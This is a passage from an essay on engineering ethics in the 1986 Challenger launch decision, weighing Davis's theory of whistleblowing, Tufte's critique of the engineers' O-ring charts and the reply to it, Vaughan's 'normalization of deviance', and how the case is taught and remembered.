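Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis as instead deriving the obligation to speak out "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". In a 2003 version quoted by CIO Wiki, employees must speak out if they believe that their firm is doing serious wrong and that their work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know. The duty applies only to current employees.

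Both men did in February 1986, and by then the wrong in question was a misleading account of the launch rather than the launch itself. On 6 February Judson Lovingood of Marshall told the commission that Thiokol had recommended launching and left out the engineers' objections. Four days later Mulloy said that everyone had concluded the predicted temperatures were not a problem. McDonald was in the room, and his silence would have helped that account go unchallenged. Davis chose Boisjoly as his test case, but the theory seems to fit McDonald at least as well. One difficulty is that Davis's condition concerns the employee's own firm, and the misleading statements came from NASA, though Thiokol did tell its engineers to keep quiet in public.

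Should either man have gone outside the chain of command before the launch? Boisjoly told Berkes in 1987 that he had no regrets, because "we were talking to the right people". He was only partly right, because although Marshall's managers could have stopped the launch, the launch director, Kennedy's director and two senior shuttle officials all told Rogers that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. A call to any of them would have bypassed several managers without involving the press. McDonald, who was at Kennedy, was in the best position to make it, and Ackerman's advice would have supported him. But he had just argued with Marshall's managers in person and had little reason to suspect they would not pass on his objections.

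There had been more time in 1985. In October, gas leaked past a seal on a warm day, which suggested that the joint was unreliable in any weather. NASA already knew about the danger and had decided to keep flying during the redesign. The astronauts did not know, a fact Allinson (1998) complained about in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*. If the engineers owed anyone a warning outside the chain of command, it was the crews. Whether they owed it is less clear, given the personal risk. Boot (2022) raises the possibility in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that whistleblowing at such risk goes beyond duty.

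### Did the engineers argue badly?

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in the graphic display of data, wrote that the engineers had the right theory but presented it so badly that nobody could see it. He thought this failure came before any question of courage. Thiokol had prepared thirteen charts for the teleconference, and none of them plotted damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, against temperature. The charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights. Both flights had blow-by, hot gas leaking past a seal, but one had flown at 53 degrees Fahrenheit and the other at 75, so NASA could reply that the problem also occurred in warm weather.

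Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have shown. It plotted every earlier flight by temperature and a damage score combining erosion, heating and blow-by, and the scores rose steeply as the temperature fell. With that chart, he claimed, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Wade Robison was a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and two of the others had been engineering students in a class there on the disaster. Boisjoly was defending his own work. Much of their argument concerns what happened on the two flights.

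| | January 1985 | October 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature at launch | 64°F | 78°F |
| Calculated O-ring temperature | 53°F | 75°F |
| Traces of blow-by | Black grease along 80 and 110 degrees of arc on two joints | Light grey grease along 30 to 40 degrees of arc |
| Tufte's damage score | 11 | 4 |

Their first complaint was that the engineers did not have the data for Tufte's chart. They knew the O-ring temperatures for only these two flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for a long list of information, including the air temperature at each launch, and had received none of it. Even with the air temperatures, someone would have had to work out the O-ring temperature for every flight, because the two could differ. Days of unusual cold had left the January booster's seals eleven degrees colder than the air.

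They also said that Tufte had measured the wrong thing. The engineers worried less about how badly the rings eroded than about whether they would seal at all. To the engineers, the warm flight did not contradict the cold one, because the same failure had been far worse in the cold. In an experiment that supported the engineers, Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact, at 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 it had not recovered after ten minutes.

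Finally, they accused Tufte of mixing O-ring temperatures for two flights with air temperatures for the rest. This charge is doubtful. Tufte labelled his axis as the temperature of the field joints, and he may well have used the calculated joint temperatures that the Rogers Commission's report had plotted for the earlier flights. If so, his axis was consistent, but he relied on figures the engineers did not have on the night.

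Robison and his co-authors also reconstructed the engineers' argument. The engineers admitted that two flights could not prove that cold caused blow-by, but they argued that nobody should launch at around 29 degrees when the coldest seals ever flown, at 53 degrees, had come close to failing. They could not argue for grounding the shuttle, because they had already lost that argument in August. The evidence against them was that seals at 47 to 50 degrees had held in four boosters fired on the ground, but the engineers gave more weight to what had happened in flight.

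This is a good defence against the charge that incompetent engineers caused seven deaths, but it does not answer Tufte's better point that flights without damage are evidence too. Lynch and Kline (2000), in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, noted that when investigators included those flights after the accident, they found that every launch below 63 degrees had O-ring trouble. The engineers had looked only at the flights with problems, which showed no pattern. With the launch-day weather and a few more weeks, they could probably have found the pattern, but they could hardly have done so in one evening. Tufte could not have known whether his chart would have changed anyone's mind.

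### Vaughan's account of routine risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought that both sides of the teleconference had inherited a decision made years earlier. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she traced how the engineers had come to accept a damaged seal as normal. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, one O-ring had 0.053 inches of erosion. The engineers blamed the putty in that joint and carried on, and that figure became a benchmark for later damage. After each new problem they found a plausible cause, made a correction and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". By January 1986, Marshall's managers could cite the engineers' own past approvals in reply to their objections.

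Her account reinterprets the best-known moment in the case. During Thiokol's private caucus that night, Jerald Mason told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Textbooks usually present this as business overruling safety. One of them, by Harris, Pritchard and Rabins, separates "proper engineering decisions" from "proper management decisions" and counts the launch as an engineering decision because lives were at stake. But Larry Wear of Marshall pointed out that everyone in the teleconference was an engineer. When engineers could not agree, experienced managers routinely made the judgment. Another Thiokol participant remembered that Lund turned to his engineers for something more to support their position, and nobody spoke.

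Vaughan also doubted Boisjoly's claim that NASA had reversed the burden of proof that night by asking Thiokol to show that the launch was unsafe. She argued that Marshall challenged every recommendation in the same way, and that this felt new because Thiokol was now recommending against a launch. Her argument is not entirely convincing. If the rule is that a contractor must prove a flight safe, a weak argument against flying does not meet that requirement, so treating both recommendations with equal scepticism changes the rule, even if nobody intended to change it.

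Lynch and Kline used Vaughan's work to criticise how ethics courses teach the case. They admired Boisjoly but called him a "near whistle-blower" because he had not prevented the disaster. They argued that few students want to copy the often tragic careers of such people, and that teaching their stories draws attention to their integrity rather than to what might have worked. They thought blaming managers was just as unhelpful if it let engineers ignore their own habits. Not every objection can stop a launch, either. Hans Mark, a former deputy head of NASA, took part in twelve shuttle launch decisions, and at every one some engineers feared a catastrophe.

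Lynch and Kline wanted students to practise noticing trouble before it became a crisis. In a typical classroom case, a boss orders an engineer, Jay, to work the calculations backwards to favour one catalyst over another, and students pick from a short list of responses. Lynch and Kline would add the history of the project and the pressures on the boss, let students write their own solution, and then have them play the boss as well. They treated real disasters in the same way. A faulty cargo door on a DC-10 airliner led to a crash that killed 346 people in 1974. Lynch and Kline pointed to a contract that made a subcontractor pay for late design changes, which gave its managers a reason to reject an engineer's plea for a redesign. Engineers often help to negotiate such contracts, so a student might one day make a difference there.

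### The case for the personal story

Allinson, who reviewed Vaughan's book for *Business Ethics Quarterly*, thought she had explained responsibility away. He refused to call it a mistake when her own evidence showed senior officials deliberately weakening NASA's safety system and cutting its testing. He borrowed an analogy from Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission. If a crack goes a third of the way through a bridge's beam, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was never supposed to crack. Vaughan had also pointed out that Marshall's managers broke no rule by keeping the dispute from their superiors, and Allinson replied that in an emergency they should have broken one.

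Allinson is unfair to Vaughan in places, since explaining why people found a risk acceptable is not approving of it. But he is right about the last night. Routine explains how the engineers came to tolerate the leaks between 1981 and 1985, but it explains much less about 27 January, when they had stopped tolerating them and said so. After that, a good deal depended on what a few people chose to say and to whom.

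When Thiokol's managers came back on the line and recommended launching, Brian Russell did not speak up. He later told Berkes that he wished he had said, "There's a dissenting view here." Saying so would have taken one sentence in an approved channel, which makes it a better example for students than anything that required Boisjoly to sacrifice his career. It also answers much of Lynch and Kline's complaint about heroes. Vaughan's account also covers little of the weeks after the accident. If McDonald had stayed in his seat then, the commission might have taken much longer to learn of the engineers' objections.

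### How people tell it now

Coverage of the fortieth anniversary in January 2026 mostly kept to the personal story. Axios quoted each of the five engineers, including Thompson, who said, "I couldn't make them listen." In his report for NPR, Berkes described the guilt that Ebeling and Russell carried, but he also explained Vaughan's idea and included Russell's admission that the leak on the warm flight had weakened their argument.

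After Challenger, NASA changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the launch team, but investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident again found that organisational barriers had kept safety information from getting through. Michael Ciannilli, who worked on launch decisions at the agency, built a programme on the lessons of Apollo, Challenger and Columbia that has involved thousands of employees and contractors. He left when NASA shed about 4,000 workers in 2025, and plans to continue the work as a contractor. Since April 2025 Russell has been speaking to mission managers at NASA's centres, twice at Marshall, with a message mainly for the people who have to listen to concerns.
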